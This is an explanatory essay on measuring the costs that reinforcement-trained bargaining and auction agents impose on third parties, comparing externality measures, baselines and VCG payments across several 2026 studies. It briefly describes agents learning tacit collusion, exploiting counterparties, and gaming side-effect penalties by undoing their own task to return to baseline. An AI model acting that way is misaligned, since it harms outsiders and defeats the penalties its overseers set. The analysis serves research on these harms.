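# Costs that trained agents impose on third parties in bargaining and trading games, and how they are measured

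## What counts as a cost to third parties

An AI agent can negotiate a contract, bid in an auction or set a shop's prices on behalf of a person or a firm. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its payoff is what it gains or loses, in points or money. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent plays the same kind of game many times and earns a reward each time, usually its own payoff, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards whatever earned more. A reward based only on the agent's own payoff is the same whether or not a deal harms a bystander. Training that works as intended can therefore produce an agent whose gains come partly from other people's losses.

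Economists call a cost to third parties a negative externality. AIER's *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?* quotes George Stigler's definition of an externality as an effect, good or bad, on "a person who was not a party to the decision". Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities* recounts that Arthur Pigou had described the same thing in 1920 without using the word. In Pigou's version, A provides a paid service to B and incidentally helps or harms other people. A cannot charge those who benefit, and those who are harmed cannot make anyone compensate them. His examples included factory smoke and the wear that cars cause to roads.

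Beyond that core meaning, economists use the word "externality" inconsistently. Lagueux collects incompatible meanings that eminent economists have given it, from missing property rights to market failure in general, and argues that they have always used it for whatever their current understanding of the market leaves out. This inconsistency has carried over into research on AI agents, where two papers can both report an "externality" but measure different things.

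### A sale and a neighbour

Suppose a seller rents out a noisy generator for a weekend. The rental costs the seller 4 and is worth 10 to the buyer, so any price between 4 and 10 leaves both better off. The seller gains the price minus 4, and the buyer gains 10 minus the price. Their joint surplus is therefore 6 at any price, and haggling only divides it. A neighbour who has no say in the deal loses 3 from the noise in one version of the example and 8 in another.

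| Outcome | Seller | Buyer | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deal at 7, neighbour loses 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Deal at 9, neighbour loses 3 | 5 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Deal at 7, neighbour loses 8 | 3 | 3 | −8 | −2 |
| Deal at 9, neighbour loses 8 | 5 | 1 | −8 | −2 |

An agent that sells for the owner, with the price minus 4 as its reward, will learn to close the deal and to push the price towards 10. The neighbour's loss has no bearing on either lesson. When that loss is 8 the traders still gain 6 between them and still want the deal, and the three people together end up 2 down. (Taxing the deal or bargaining with the neighbour would help only because either one makes the traders feel the 8.)

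Designing a measure is harder when the outsider loses less than the traders gain. If a neighbour loses 3 but the deal still raises the total payoff, the neighbour has clearly borne a cost. A measure of the total can miss that loss, and a measure of the neighbour's loss may not show whether the total fell.

### Third party to which agreement?

The neighbour in that story is a complete outsider. In most games that researchers use to train or test agents, those who lose out are also players, and whether they count as third parties depends on which agreement is being considered.

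Suppose three bidders in an auction value an item at 10, 7 and 3. The price rises until only one bidder remains, so the first bidder wins at about 7. The sale is an agreement between the winner and the seller, and the two losing bidders are third parties to it. If the bidders with values of 10 and 7 agree beforehand that only one of them will bid, the price stops at about 3 and the seller gets about 4 less. The seller is a party to the sale but a third party to the bidders' pact, because the seller had no say in it.

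Real bidding rings have outsiders of both kinds. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) uses a year of records from a ring of 11 stamp dealers who colluded for 15 to 20 years at auctions, mostly in New York. Before each public auction, the dealers held a private one among themselves. The winner got the right to the lot, and his bid became the ring's limit in the public auction. If other members had bid more in the private auction than the eventual public price, he paid them for standing aside. These payments rose with a member's private bid, so members bid more than the stamps were worth to them.

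That quirk harmed outside bidders as well as sellers. Asker estimates that sellers lost on 27 percent of the lots the ring won, compared with an auction in which every dealer bid for himself, and that the price on those lots was 17 percent lower on average. Dealers and collectors outside the ring sometimes paid more for a lot because of the inflated limit, and sometimes lost a lot to the ring that they valued more highly. Their losses were probably at least as large as the sellers', but this estimate is less certain because the records did not include the outsiders' losing bids. Asker bracketed the missing values between two assumptions, and the one less favourable to the finding sets outsiders' losses at zero by construction.

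### Losses that run through prices

In the three-bidder auction, the seller loses 4 and the ring gains all of it. The item still goes to the bidder who values it at 10, so the total is still 10. The neighbour's loss of 8 is different because the lost sleep isn't transferred to anyone.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, set out the traditional distinction between technological and pecuniary externalities. A technological externality affects another person's well-being or profit directly, as noise does. A pecuniary externality affects other people only through prices. Pigou's successors came to treat only the technological kind as genuine. Lagueux traces this view to a debate between the 1920s and the 1940s. Pigou's critics won it by arguing that when a growing industry bids up the price of land, landowners receive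 the increase as rent, and society uses up no more land than before.

A new buyer can make existing buyers worse off without lowering the combined gains of buyers and sellers. If exactly 100 units are for sale at a price of 10, and 100 people buy one each, a newcomer who wants a unit has to bid the price up until an existing buyer drops out. Say this happens at 10.10. The other 99 buyers each pay 0.10 more, or 9.90 in total. The buyer who drops out valued the unit at between 10 and 10.10, so he loses at most 0.10. Up to 100 people are therefore worse off, with a combined loss of at most 10, while the sellers receive 0.10 more on each of 100 units and gain exactly 10.

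This depends on conditions that Greenwald and Stiglitz spell out: the price change is small, everyone takes prices as given, and prices reflect what things really cost. Suppose instead that the sellers have stopped competing and charge 10 for something that costs them 4 to make. They raise the price to 10.10 and lose one sale in a hundred. They gain 9.90 on the 99 remaining sales and lose a profit of 6 on the missing one, for a net gain of 3.90. The buyers lose between 9.90 and 10, and about 6 of that goes to no one. When prices are already well above cost, a further rise destroys value as well as transferring it. Agents create this situation when they learn not to undercut each other.

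Missing markets have a similar effect even when everyone competes. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) models an economy with two groups of producers, two goods and two equally likely states of the world, in which nobody can buy insurance. Each group is better at producing in a different state. Producers protect themselves by putting effort into the state in which they do badly, and each ends up with an expected utility of 1.2091. If all of them hedged a little less, each would get 1.2106. No producer can achieve this alone, because the gain comes through prices that depend on what everyone makes. The gain is about 0.1 percent, so the example shows that price effects can cause waste but gives little idea of how much. In a second example, producers take too much risk instead.

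Greenwald and Stiglitz generalise the point to economies with imperfect information and incomplete markets, which they say are, "for practical purposes, all economies". In such economies, effects that look purely pecuniary also affect welfare. In one of their cases, buyers know only the average quality of the goods on offer, so anyone who brings worse goods to the market lowers the quality every buyer can expect, although no individual trade looks harmful. The gains and losses from a price change therefore cancel out only in a special case, which is useful mainly for identifying which part of a price effect is transfer and which part is waste.

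Another objection does not depend on efficiency. The hundred buyers who pay more are not compensated when some sellers get richer. *When Jack and Jill Make a Deal* (1992), an essay on the justice of such spillovers, treats side effects on outsiders as ordinary in human dealings and faults both natural-rights theories and welfare economics for treating them as exceptions. According to *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, the philosophers Richard Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson both concluded in 2022, by different arguments, that harming people through prices is in some sense morally problematic. On this view, people should at least be aware of how their buying and selling affects others.

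Whether to count harms that occur through prices and lost sales matters for trading agents, because most of their effects on others occur that way. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) proposes a training method, SEPO, that subtracts penalties from an agent's reward. Its introductory example is two purchasing agents that settle into a price pattern that benefits both of their clients but raises costs for consumers further down the line. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has language models run eight simulated companies in a shared market, and uses "externality" to mean the change in a rival company's financial result. It suggests that one way this happens is that a company captures customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival. An economist who counted only technological effects would exclude most of the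 harms described in both papers.

Counting price effects can also mislead if only one side of the market is counted. Yan and colleagues score each company by its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what the company was worth at the start. The score leaves out customers. If one company cut its prices and forced the others to follow, the rivals' scores could fall by exactly what their customers saved, and the total across companies would show a loss when money had only moved from companies to customers. Similarly, in the three-bidder auction, the ring cost the seller 4 but cost all the parties combined nothing. Both figures are correct, but anyone who wants to know whom an agent harms needs the seller's figure.

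### Exploitation, collusion and waste

Three other things often travel under the same heading, and the generator helps to separate them.

If the agent talks the buyer up from 7 to 9, the buyer loses 2 and the neighbour loses nothing further. This is exploitation of a counterparty, the player who makes the deal with the agent. It may be objectionable, particularly if the agent lied, but the buyer took part in the bargain and could have walked away. Arumugam and colleagues use the related term exploitability for how much adversarial opponents gain at the agent's expense. Others cannot easily take advantage of an agent with low exploitability, but that agent may still exploit the buyer or harm the neighbour.

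Collusion is a kind of conduct, and it usually causes an externality cost, which is a kind of loss. If two owners of generators could each supply the job for 4, competition would push the price down towards 4, and if they tacitly hold it at 9, the buyer pays 5 more. But collusion can also benefit outsiders. Under one of Asker's two assumptions, the stamp ring's overbidding pushed the price above the competitive level on 19 percent of the lots it won, so the sellers of those lots gained. Outsiders can also be harmed without collusion, as when the single seller of the generator disturbs the neighbour. SEPO's separate penalties for collusion risk and for externality cost, meaning harm outside the two players' own interaction, are therefore sound.

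The last of the three is joint waste, the surplus that the bargainers lose when they fail to agree. If the agent holds out for 9.90 and the buyer gives up, the two of them lose a surplus of 6 and the neighbour loses nothing. If the noise would have cost the neighbour 8, the failed negotiation improves the total by 2. A measure that rises whenever talks break down tracks the bargainers' own losses, and it can rise even when the total, including the effect on a bystander, improves.

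### Worse off than when?

To say that someone lost, one needs a situation to compare with, the baseline. Write $u_i$ for the payoff of person $i$ and leave the agent $A$ out of the sum. The cost that the agent imposes on others is then

$$C = \sum_{i \neq A} u_i(\text{baseline}) \; - \; \sum_{i \neq A} u_i(\text{with the agent}).$$

A positive $C$ means the others are worse off with the agent than under the baseline. Yan and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a harmful effect is negative in their results.

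The measured cost depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose the agent sells the generator for 7, the neighbour loses 8, and the baseline is no sale. Counting only the neighbour gives a cost of 8. Counting the buyer as well gives 5, because the buyer gains 3. If the agent then raises the price to 9, the cost with the buyer included rises to 7, although the neighbour's loss is unchanged. Including the counterparty therefore mixes harm to outsiders with the effect of hard bargaining. Any sum can also hide a loss behind a gain. If an agent makes one rival worse off by 4 and another better off by 4, the total cost is zero, which is a reason to report each person's change before adding them up.

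The baseline makes at least as much difference. Five are in common use, and the same sale, with the neighbour alone in the sum and a loss of 8, gives different answers under them:

- With the agent absent, and assuming that the owner has no other way to sell, there is no sale and the cost is 8.
- With the agent passive, in its place but taking no new action, the cost is 8 if silence means no sale and 0 if an earlier offer still stands and the buyer accepts it.
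- With a reference policy in the agent's place, meaning some fixed way of playing, the cost is 0 if that simpler seller would have closed the deal too.
- With the same model before training, the cost is 4 on average if the untrained model closed half of such deals.
- With the best attainable outcome, the one with the highest total, the cost is 8 because the best outcome is no sale; but for a neighbour who stood to lose only 3, the sale itself would be best and the cost would be 0.

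The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing the outcome with what would happen if the agent were absent or passive shows what the neighbour has to put up with. A reference policy suits a buyer who will use some AI system in that role anyway, and a comparison with the untrained model isolates the effect of training. The best attainable outcome differs from the other baselines because using it can mean that a loss of 3 counts as no cost.

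Passivity looks like the natural zero, and researchers on AI safety have worked with it for years. Work on side effects penalises an agent for changing its surroundings, and as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, the usual point of comparison there is a scenario in which the agent takes no action. It has turned out to be harder to specify than it sounds. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers three versions:

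- Comparing the world with its starting state charges the agent for changes that other people make, so the agent has a reason to interfere with them.
- Comparing it with a world where the agent did nothing from the beginning avoids that. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that an agent can then collect its reward and afterwards undo the results of its own task, simply to get back to the baseline.
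- Comparing it with a world where the agent skipped only its latest action removes this incentive and misses delayed effects, unless one also simulates both worlds forward and compares what follows.

Doing nothing can also cause harm, as the 2021 paper stresses. If a selling agent takes an order and then stands idle, the buyer is left without a generator on Saturday morning, which is worse for the buyer than a late delivery.

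The stamp ring shows how much the choice of baseline can change a real estimate. The ring destroyed less than one percent of the value at stake compared with an auction in which its members bid competitively. But it appears beneficial when compared with an auction without those dealers, since Asker estimates that excluding them would have destroyed 8 percent.

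## Two-player games: what both sides lose together

The SEPO paper's experiments contain nobody like the consumers who lose out in its introductory example. Arumugam and colleagues, who work at Amazon, published them in May 2026. They trained two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B-it from Google DeepMind and Qwen 3.5-4B from Alibaba's Qwen team, each with about four billion parameters. The models read a description of a game in words and write down a move. Their opponents are simple scripted players, such as one that always betrays its partner. There are five games:

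- a prisoner's dilemma of eight rounds, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect;
- a sealed-bid auction of six rounds;
- a negotiation of four rounds over ten identical units;
- a negotiation of four rounds over books, hats and balls, which each player values differently;
- Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, played for six hands.

The paper defines externality cost as harm "outside the bilateral interaction" and lists measures for it by type of game. For social dilemmas, where each player's incentives work against the joint good, the measure is the welfare shortfall. For auctions it is allocative inefficiency, the value lost when an item goes to the bidder who values it less, and for negotiation it is the breakdown rate. The list also includes depletion for resource games, although none of the paper's five games is one, and it gives no externality cost for poker.

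All five games have two players, and nobody else has a payoff. (The auction implies a seller, but the rules don't include the seller's revenue.) Taken literally, the definition would therefore give a cost of zero in every game. The study reports costs well above zero in four of them, so the numbers must measure something else. The paper gives no formulas, but all its reported values lie between 0 and 1, so each is probably a fraction.

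### The prisoner's dilemma

Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The welfare shortfall is the gap between the best attainable joint surplus $S^*$, here 6, and the joint surplus $S$ that the players achieve. As a fraction it is

$$W = \frac{S^* - S}{S^*}.$$

| Agent's move | Partner's move | Agent gets | Partner gets | Shortfall | Partner's loss compared with mutual cooperation |
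|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 in 6 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 1 in 6 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 1 in 6 | −2 (a gain) |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 4 in 6 | 2 |

When an agent defects on a cooperating partner, the partner loses all 3 points it would have had, compared with only 2 under mutual defection. Yet exploitation gets a quarter of the score that mutual defection gets.

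This happens because a shortfall adds up everyone's gains and losses, including the agent's. When the agent exploits its partner, the partner loses 3 and the agent gains 2 compared with mutual cooperation, so the shortfall is 1. When both defect, each loses 2, so the shortfall is 4. Half of that is the agent's own loss, which its payoff already includes.

The partner's loss depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is what the partner would have received for the same move if the agent had cooperated. A cooperating partner still loses 3 when the agent defects, but a defecting partner now loses 4, because it would have received 5 as the only defector. Mutual defection therefore causes the larger loss on this baseline, but the difference of 1 is only a third of what the partner loses when exploited.

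The score also doesn't show which player defected. When the agent cooperates and the partner defects, the agent gets nothing and the shortfall is again 1 out of 6, so an exploited agent gets the same score as one that exploits its partner.

Over eight rounds, an agent that always defects collects 40 points against a partner that always cooperates, and the partner gets 0. Mutual cooperation would have given them 24 each, so the shortfall is 0.17. Against "grim trigger", a scripted player that cooperates until its first betrayal and defects from then on, the same agent gets 12, the partner gets 7, and the shortfall is 0.60. The agent's policy is identical in both games. Compared with mutual cooperation, the partner that always cooperates loses 24 points and grim trigger loses 17, yet the shortfall is less than a third as large in the first game.

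If a lone defector got 6 points instead of 5, the two players' total would rise to 6 and the cost, measured as the shortfall, would fall to zero, even though the exploited partner would still get 0.

The shortfall becomes a worse measure when outsiders are involved, because it can be zero even when the players' choices harm them. The SEPO study draws on *GTBench* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, which includes the traditional prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects each get a year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets three years. Both staying silent keeps the total number of years lowest, so the shortfall is zero, but if the two are guilty, their victims may well prefer that they testify. Likewise, two shops can "cooperate" by keeping their prices high, and their joint surplus is then highest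 when their customers pay the most.

### Ten units to divide

In the simpler negotiation game, both players name a whole number from 1 to 9 at the same time. If the two demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing and the round is a breakdown. The breakdown rate is the share of rounds that end this way.

| Agent demands | Other player demands | Agent gets | Other player gets | Breakdown | Units lost |
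|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | no | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | no | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | no | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | yes | 10 |

An agent that takes 8 and leaves 2 is assigned no cost, the same as an agent that splits evenly. An agent that asks for half and meets a demand for 8 is assigned the maximum cost, although most people would blame the other player. One of the study's scripted opponents always demands 8, so an agent can avoid breakdowns against it only by asking for 2 or less. A low breakdown rate can therefore mean that the agent gave in. Demands of 6 and 3 leave one unit unclaimed, which the breakdown rate doesn't include.

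The breakdown rate is one part of the welfare shortfall. If $B$ is the breakdown rate and $w$ is the average share of the surplus that the players waste when they do agree, then in this game

$$W = B + (1 - B)\,w.$$

Using $B$ alone amounts to assuming that agreed deals waste nothing.

Whether talks fail also depends on both sides. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) treats the deal rate (one minus the breakdown rate) as a property of the pair. An early experiment shows how much the partner can matter. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a model to imitate people bargaining over a few items. They then trained a second version to maximise its own score and let it plan ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation.

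When the imitation model played against itself, 87.9 percent of the talks ended in a deal and each side averaged about 5.5 points out of 10. When the score-maximising version played against the imitation model, breakdowns more than halved, with 94.4 percent of talks ending in a deal, but the imitation model's average fell to 4.2.

People, by contrast, reached a deal with the imitation model 76.5 percent of the time but with the score-maximising version only 57.2 percent, often because they would rather leave with nothing than yield to a partner that kept repeating its demand. They scored 5.8 on average with the imitation model and 4.2 with the score-maximising version. By rough arithmetic, failed deals account for about four fifths of that difference and worse terms for the rest. The breakdown rate therefore tracked the harm to counterparties fairly well when they were willing to walk away,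 but it moved in the opposite direction to the harm when they weren't.

### Books, hats and balls

The SEPO study's other negotiation game derives from the one in that experiment. Lewis and colleagues had two players chat in English about how to divide books, hats and balls, with private values that made the whole pool worth 10 points to each. *GTBench* turned this into a sequence of proposals and messages, in which a player can agree or ask for something else. In Arumugam and colleagues' still simpler version, the pool holds one to four of each item, and a player's private values for one book, one hat and one ball add up to 10. In each round, each player submits a demand, such as two books, no hats and one ball. If the demands together fit within the pool, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

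Both players can do well when they value items differently, which isn't possible when they divide a single pile of identical units. Suppose the pool has two books, two hats and one ball. The agent values each book at 7 and each hat at 1, while the other player values each book at 1 and each hat at 7. Both value the ball at 2.

| Outcome | Agent gets | Other player gets | Total | Share of best total lost |
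|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the books, other player the rest | 14 | 16 | 30 | 0% |
| One book and one hat each, ball to the other player | 8 | 10 | 18 | 40% |
| Agent takes the books and hats, other player the ball | 16 | 2 | 18 | 40% |
| Agent takes the hats and ball, other player the books | 4 | 2 | 6 | 80% |
| Both demand both books | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first four outcomes are all deals, so their breakdown rate is zero, even though the worst of them destroys 80 percent of the value. A full welfare shortfall would capture that loss, but it would be 40 percent for both the fairly even split and the split in which the agent takes nearly everything.

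Researchers often report the share of deals that are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. A Pareto-optimal deal can still fall short of the best total. If the agent took the whole pool, for example, it would get 18 and the other player 0. That outcome is Pareto optimal because any change that helped the other player would leave the agent with less, but its total is 12 below the best.

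Current language models rarely fail to agree when they can talk, and much of the value they lose is lost through poor deals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations over five issues with private values. The agents agreed in 96.2 percent of them, but the average deal lost 20.5 percent of the available joint value. A random choice among the packages acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1 percent. In each negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet 76.6 percent of the deals did not include that outcome. Even if every failed negotiation counts as a total loss, failures account for only about a sixth of the value lost.

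Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, found a larger gap with five models and 160 simulated purchases, rentals and rides. They write the best attainable joint surplus as

$$Z_{\max} = \max_{C}\,[\,U_b(C) + U_s(C)\,],$$

where $U_b$ and $U_s$ are what the buyer and the seller gain from a contract $C$. The price drops out, as it did in the generator sale. Only terms such as delivery time or the length of a lease can raise the total. Depending on the model, between 0.6 and 8.2 percent of the talks ran out of time, while the agreed contracts left on average 33 to 43 percent of $Z_{\max}$ unclaimed. Efficient deals were often lopsided too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the best total in 21.2 percent of its agreements, but only 8.5 percent were both efficient and reasonably even.

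Delay is another loss that a count of failed talks leaves out. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier, of which 98.9 percent ended in a deal. The contracts captured 95.4 percent of the best possible surplus, not counting losses from delay. But the agents took 2.98 rounds on average where theory predicts 1.25, and this delay used up 21 to 34 percent of the surplus, depending on how impatient the two sides were. Liang and Xu chose those rates of impatience as a stress test, so the range shows how large the loss could become and isn't an estimate for real firms.

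Breakdowns are much more common in the SEPO study, where most of the untrained models have an externality cost of 0.70 in negotiation. This is probably because players name their demands simultaneously and cannot accept an offer. The breakdown rate therefore captures more of the waste than it would if players negotiated in conversation.

### Deals that ought to fail

In both SEPO negotiation games a player can never do worse than zero by making a deal, so every failure to agree is a missed opportunity. But in ordinary bargaining, if a buyer will pay at most 50 and the seller needs at least 60, any deal leaves at least one of them worse off than no deal. About a third of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generate are of this kind, and in those they count a lower deal rate as better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, also score the two kinds of bargain separately.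 They found that the leading models close nearly all the deals worth closing but differ in how much they gain from them.

Agents sometimes accept losing deals. In Liang and Xu's experiment, models in the weakest of three tiers accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Measuring only the breakdown rate would count these contracts as successes.

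Training can make this worse. Bergemann and colleagues first taught open models to hold out for good terms by having them copy example negotiations, then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning brought the deal rate back up, but the models got worse terms than they had after the first stage. The researchers attributed this to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a losing deal. Penalizing every failed negotiation has the same defect when some deals are bad.

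### Why poker gets a zero

In Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip into the pot and gets one of three cards: a jack, a queen or a king. They can then pass or bet. If one player bets and the other folds, the bettor takes the pot. Otherwise, the higher card wins. Arumugam and colleagues set the externality penalty to zero because the game is zero-sum.

In poker, every chip the agent wins is a chip the other player loses. If the agent bets with the king and the other player calls with the queen, at one chip per bet, the agent gains 2 and the other player loses 2. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so no outcome has a better total than any other and there is no shortfall. If the cost were measured as the other player's loss instead, it would be as large as the agent's winnings.

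There is also a practical reason to leave out the other player's losses. Suppose the agent's reward were its winnings $u$ minus a weight $\lambda$ times the other player's losses. Since the other player loses $u$, the reward would be $(1-\lambda)u$. At a weight of 1, the agent would have no reason to prefer winning to losing, and at any higher weight it would learn to lose.

The zero is therefore correct for joint waste, and also for harm to outsiders as long as nobody outside the game has a stake in it. But a zero-sum game can still harm outsiders. If the loser was playing with the rent money, the rest of the household is worse off, even though the two players' gains and losses add up to zero.

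### When waste is worth measuring

The zero in poker is consistent with the study's other results if they are all read as joint waste, meaning value that the two players could have had between them but didn't get. The shortfall in the prisoner's dilemma, the misallocated item in the auction and the failed negotiation are all examples. The breakdown rate is a crude measure of this waste because it counts only the rounds in which the players lose everything. None of these measures isolates the agent's effect on the other player, and none can capture harm to a third party because the games have no third party.

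Joint waste can still be worth reducing, because the same model may well act for buyers in some deals and for sellers in others. If its users are equally likely to be on either side, one user's loss from hard bargaining is another's gain, and the welfare shortfall is what they lose as a group. For them it makes sense that mutual defection, which destroys 4 points, scores worse than exploitation, which destroys 1. This argument fails if the same people always have the better agent.

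Waste is also easier to observe than harm to outsiders. Calculating a shortfall requires only the players' payoffs, and a breakdown rate is just the share of talks that fail. The breakdown rate can therefore be used outside the laboratory, where the parties keep their values private. Li and colleagues could calculate the lost value only because they had assigned the values, and they warn that a user reading the transcripts would not notice the loss.

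The breakdown rate can also serve as a proxy for losses to third parties. When a transport company and its union fail to agree, commuters are stranded, and when a hospital and its supplier fail to agree, patients may go without treatment. If each deal is worth $g$ to outsiders on average, then with a breakdown rate of $B$ they lose $B \times g$ per negotiation. When $g$ is positive, as it is for the commuters and patients, reducing breakdowns helps outsiders even if nobody has measured their losses directly. For the generator's neighbour $g$ is negative, so an agent with fewer failed talks gets a better score but does more harm.

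## Auctions: misallocated items, displaced bidders and lost revenue

Negotiators waste value when they fail to agree or settle on a poor deal. An auction nearly always ends in a sale, so it wastes value mainly when the item goes to a bidder who doesn't value it most. Arumugam and colleagues count this allocative inefficiency as the externality cost in SEPO's auction.

In that game, two players bid for an item in each of six rounds. Each player has a private value for the item, either 2 or 4 with equal probability, and submits a sealed bid of 1, 2 or 3. Each round is a first-price auction, meaning the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The winner earns its value minus its bid, and the loser earns nothing. If the bids are equal, the players split the result.

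A natural way to calculate the inefficiency is as the fraction of the best attainable value that the auction fails to deliver,

$$I = \frac{v_{\max} - v_{\text{winner}}}{v_{\max}},$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the highest value among the bidders and $v_{\text{winner}}$ is the winner's. The price drops out, as it did in the generator sale. With values of 2 and 4, the inefficiency is 50 percent if the wrong player wins outright and zero if the right one does.

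The SEPO study reports costs as high as 0.49, which is too high to be an average of this fraction. If the players draw their values independently, the values differ in only half the rounds, so the average could not exceed 0.25 even if the wrong player won every time. The reported costs may be the average number of units lost per round, which would be about 0.5 if chance decided who won.

### Three rounds of bidding

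Suppose that the game also had a seller, who keeps the winning bid. Three possible rounds then look like this, with averages where the bids tie:

| Case | Agent | Rival | Agent gets | Rival gets | Seller gets | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | values it at 4, bids 2 | values it at 2, bids 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| B | values it at 2, bids 3 | values it at 4, bids 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 50% |
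| C | values it at 4, bids 1 | values it at 4, bids 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0% |

In case A the player who values the item more wins it, so the inefficiency is rightly zero. The rival is still worse off, because without the agent it would have won with its bid of 1 and gained 1. The seller gets 2 instead of 1.

In case B the agent pays 3 for an item worth 2 to it, and the auction produces half the value it could have. One of SEPO's scripted opponents plays this way, always bidding 3 regardless of the item's value to it. If the players in case B swap places, the agent has the higher value and loses to an opponent that overbids. The inefficiency is again 50 percent, so a penalty on inefficiency would penalize the agent even though it harmed nobody. The opponent and the seller would have ended up with exactly the same if the agent had not taken part.

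In case C, no value is lost whoever wins, since both players value the item equally. But the seller gets 1, when it would have got 3 if both had bid 3. Low bids are not stable in a single round, because a player who raised its bid to 2 would win outright and earn 2 instead of 1.5. Bids that stay at 1 round after round therefore suggest tacit cooperation, which some learning bidders settle into. SEPO handles this kind of harm through a separate penalty for collusion risk, which depends on how often the agent joins in when its partner bids low and not on how much revenue the seller loses.

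### Charging the winner for displacement

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, in successive papers, worked out an auction that charges each bidder for the loss that its presence causes to the others. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment for agent $A$ is

$$p^{\text{VCG}}_A = \max_{x}\sum_{i \neq A} v_i(x) \; - \; \sum_{i \neq A} v_i(x^*),$$

where $v_i(x)$ is what outcome $x$ is worth to bidder $i$ before any payments, and $x^*$ is the outcome that the auction selects with the agent present. The maximum runs over the outcomes that would be possible if the agent were absent.

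In case A, the rival would get an item worth 2 if the agent were absent, but gets nothing when the agent takes part. The payment is therefore 2 − 0 = 2, which happens to equal the agent's bid. With a single item, the payment is always the highest value among the other bidders.

This payment leads directly to a measure of harm. Without the agent, the rival would have bought the item, and the rival and the seller would have had the rival's value $v_R$ to share between them at any price. When the agent wins and pays $p$, the rival has nothing and the seller has $p$. Compared with the agent's absence, the two of them together lose

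$$C = v_R - p = p^{\text{VCG}}_A - p.$$

If the agent pays the full VCG payment, the rival and the seller together lose nothing. The last column of the following table shows the formula's result with the sign reversed. The split between rival and seller assumes that the rival would have made the same bid without the agent.

| Case | VCG payment | Agent pays | Rival's change | Seller's change | Both together |
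|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 2 on average | 0.5 on average | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

In case B the auction loses 2 units of value. The agent bears one unit by overpaying, and the rival and seller together bear the other. In case C the agent wins half the time and, when it does, pays 1 instead of the VCG payment of 4. Comparing revenue with and without the agent doesn't show the seller's loss, because a rival bidding 1 alone would have paid no more than the two players did. The loss appears only against a baseline in which both players compete.

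A bidder facing VCG payments has no reason to lie about its value. Its gain from winning a single item is its own value minus the next-highest bidder's value, which is positive only if it values the item most. But the payment goes to the seller, not to the displaced bidder, so in case A the rival is still 1 worse off even though the agent has paid for all the harm it did.

Winners' individual payments don't add up to the harm they cause together. Suppose two adjoining market stalls are for rent. The agent wants one stall and values it at 7, another trader wants one and values it at 4, and a restaurant needs both and values the pair at 9. The stalls should go to the two traders, for a total value of 11. Each trader pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. Without the agent, the restaurant would get both stalls, so the others would get a value of 9 instead of 4, and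 the agent pays 9 − 4 = 5. The other trader likewise pays 9 − 7 = 2. The payments total 7, but the restaurant loses stalls worth 9 to it, because each payment is calculated by removing only one trader.

### How much value goes to the wrong bidder

Bidders in first-price auctions shade their bids, meaning they bid below their value to keep a profit. The auction can misallocate an item when some bidders shade more than others. If a bidder who values the item at 10 bids 6 and one who values it at 8 bids 7, the second bidder wins and 20 percent of the possible value is lost.

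*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much value can be lost when AI models bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The value to a model of winning is the expected reward for its answer minus the cost of producing it. In the worst case, an auction in equilibrium, where no bidder could do better by bidding differently, loses $1/e$ of the best attainable value, or about 37 percent. If the bidders' values are statistically independent, the worst-case loss is 13.5 percent.

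Close competition lowers the limit. Suppose that at least two bidders always have values of at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the expected top value. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the auction then delivers at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{e}$$

of the best attainable value, because the runner-up stops the winning bid from falling too low. With $\alpha$ at one half, the guarantee rises from 63 to 82 percent.

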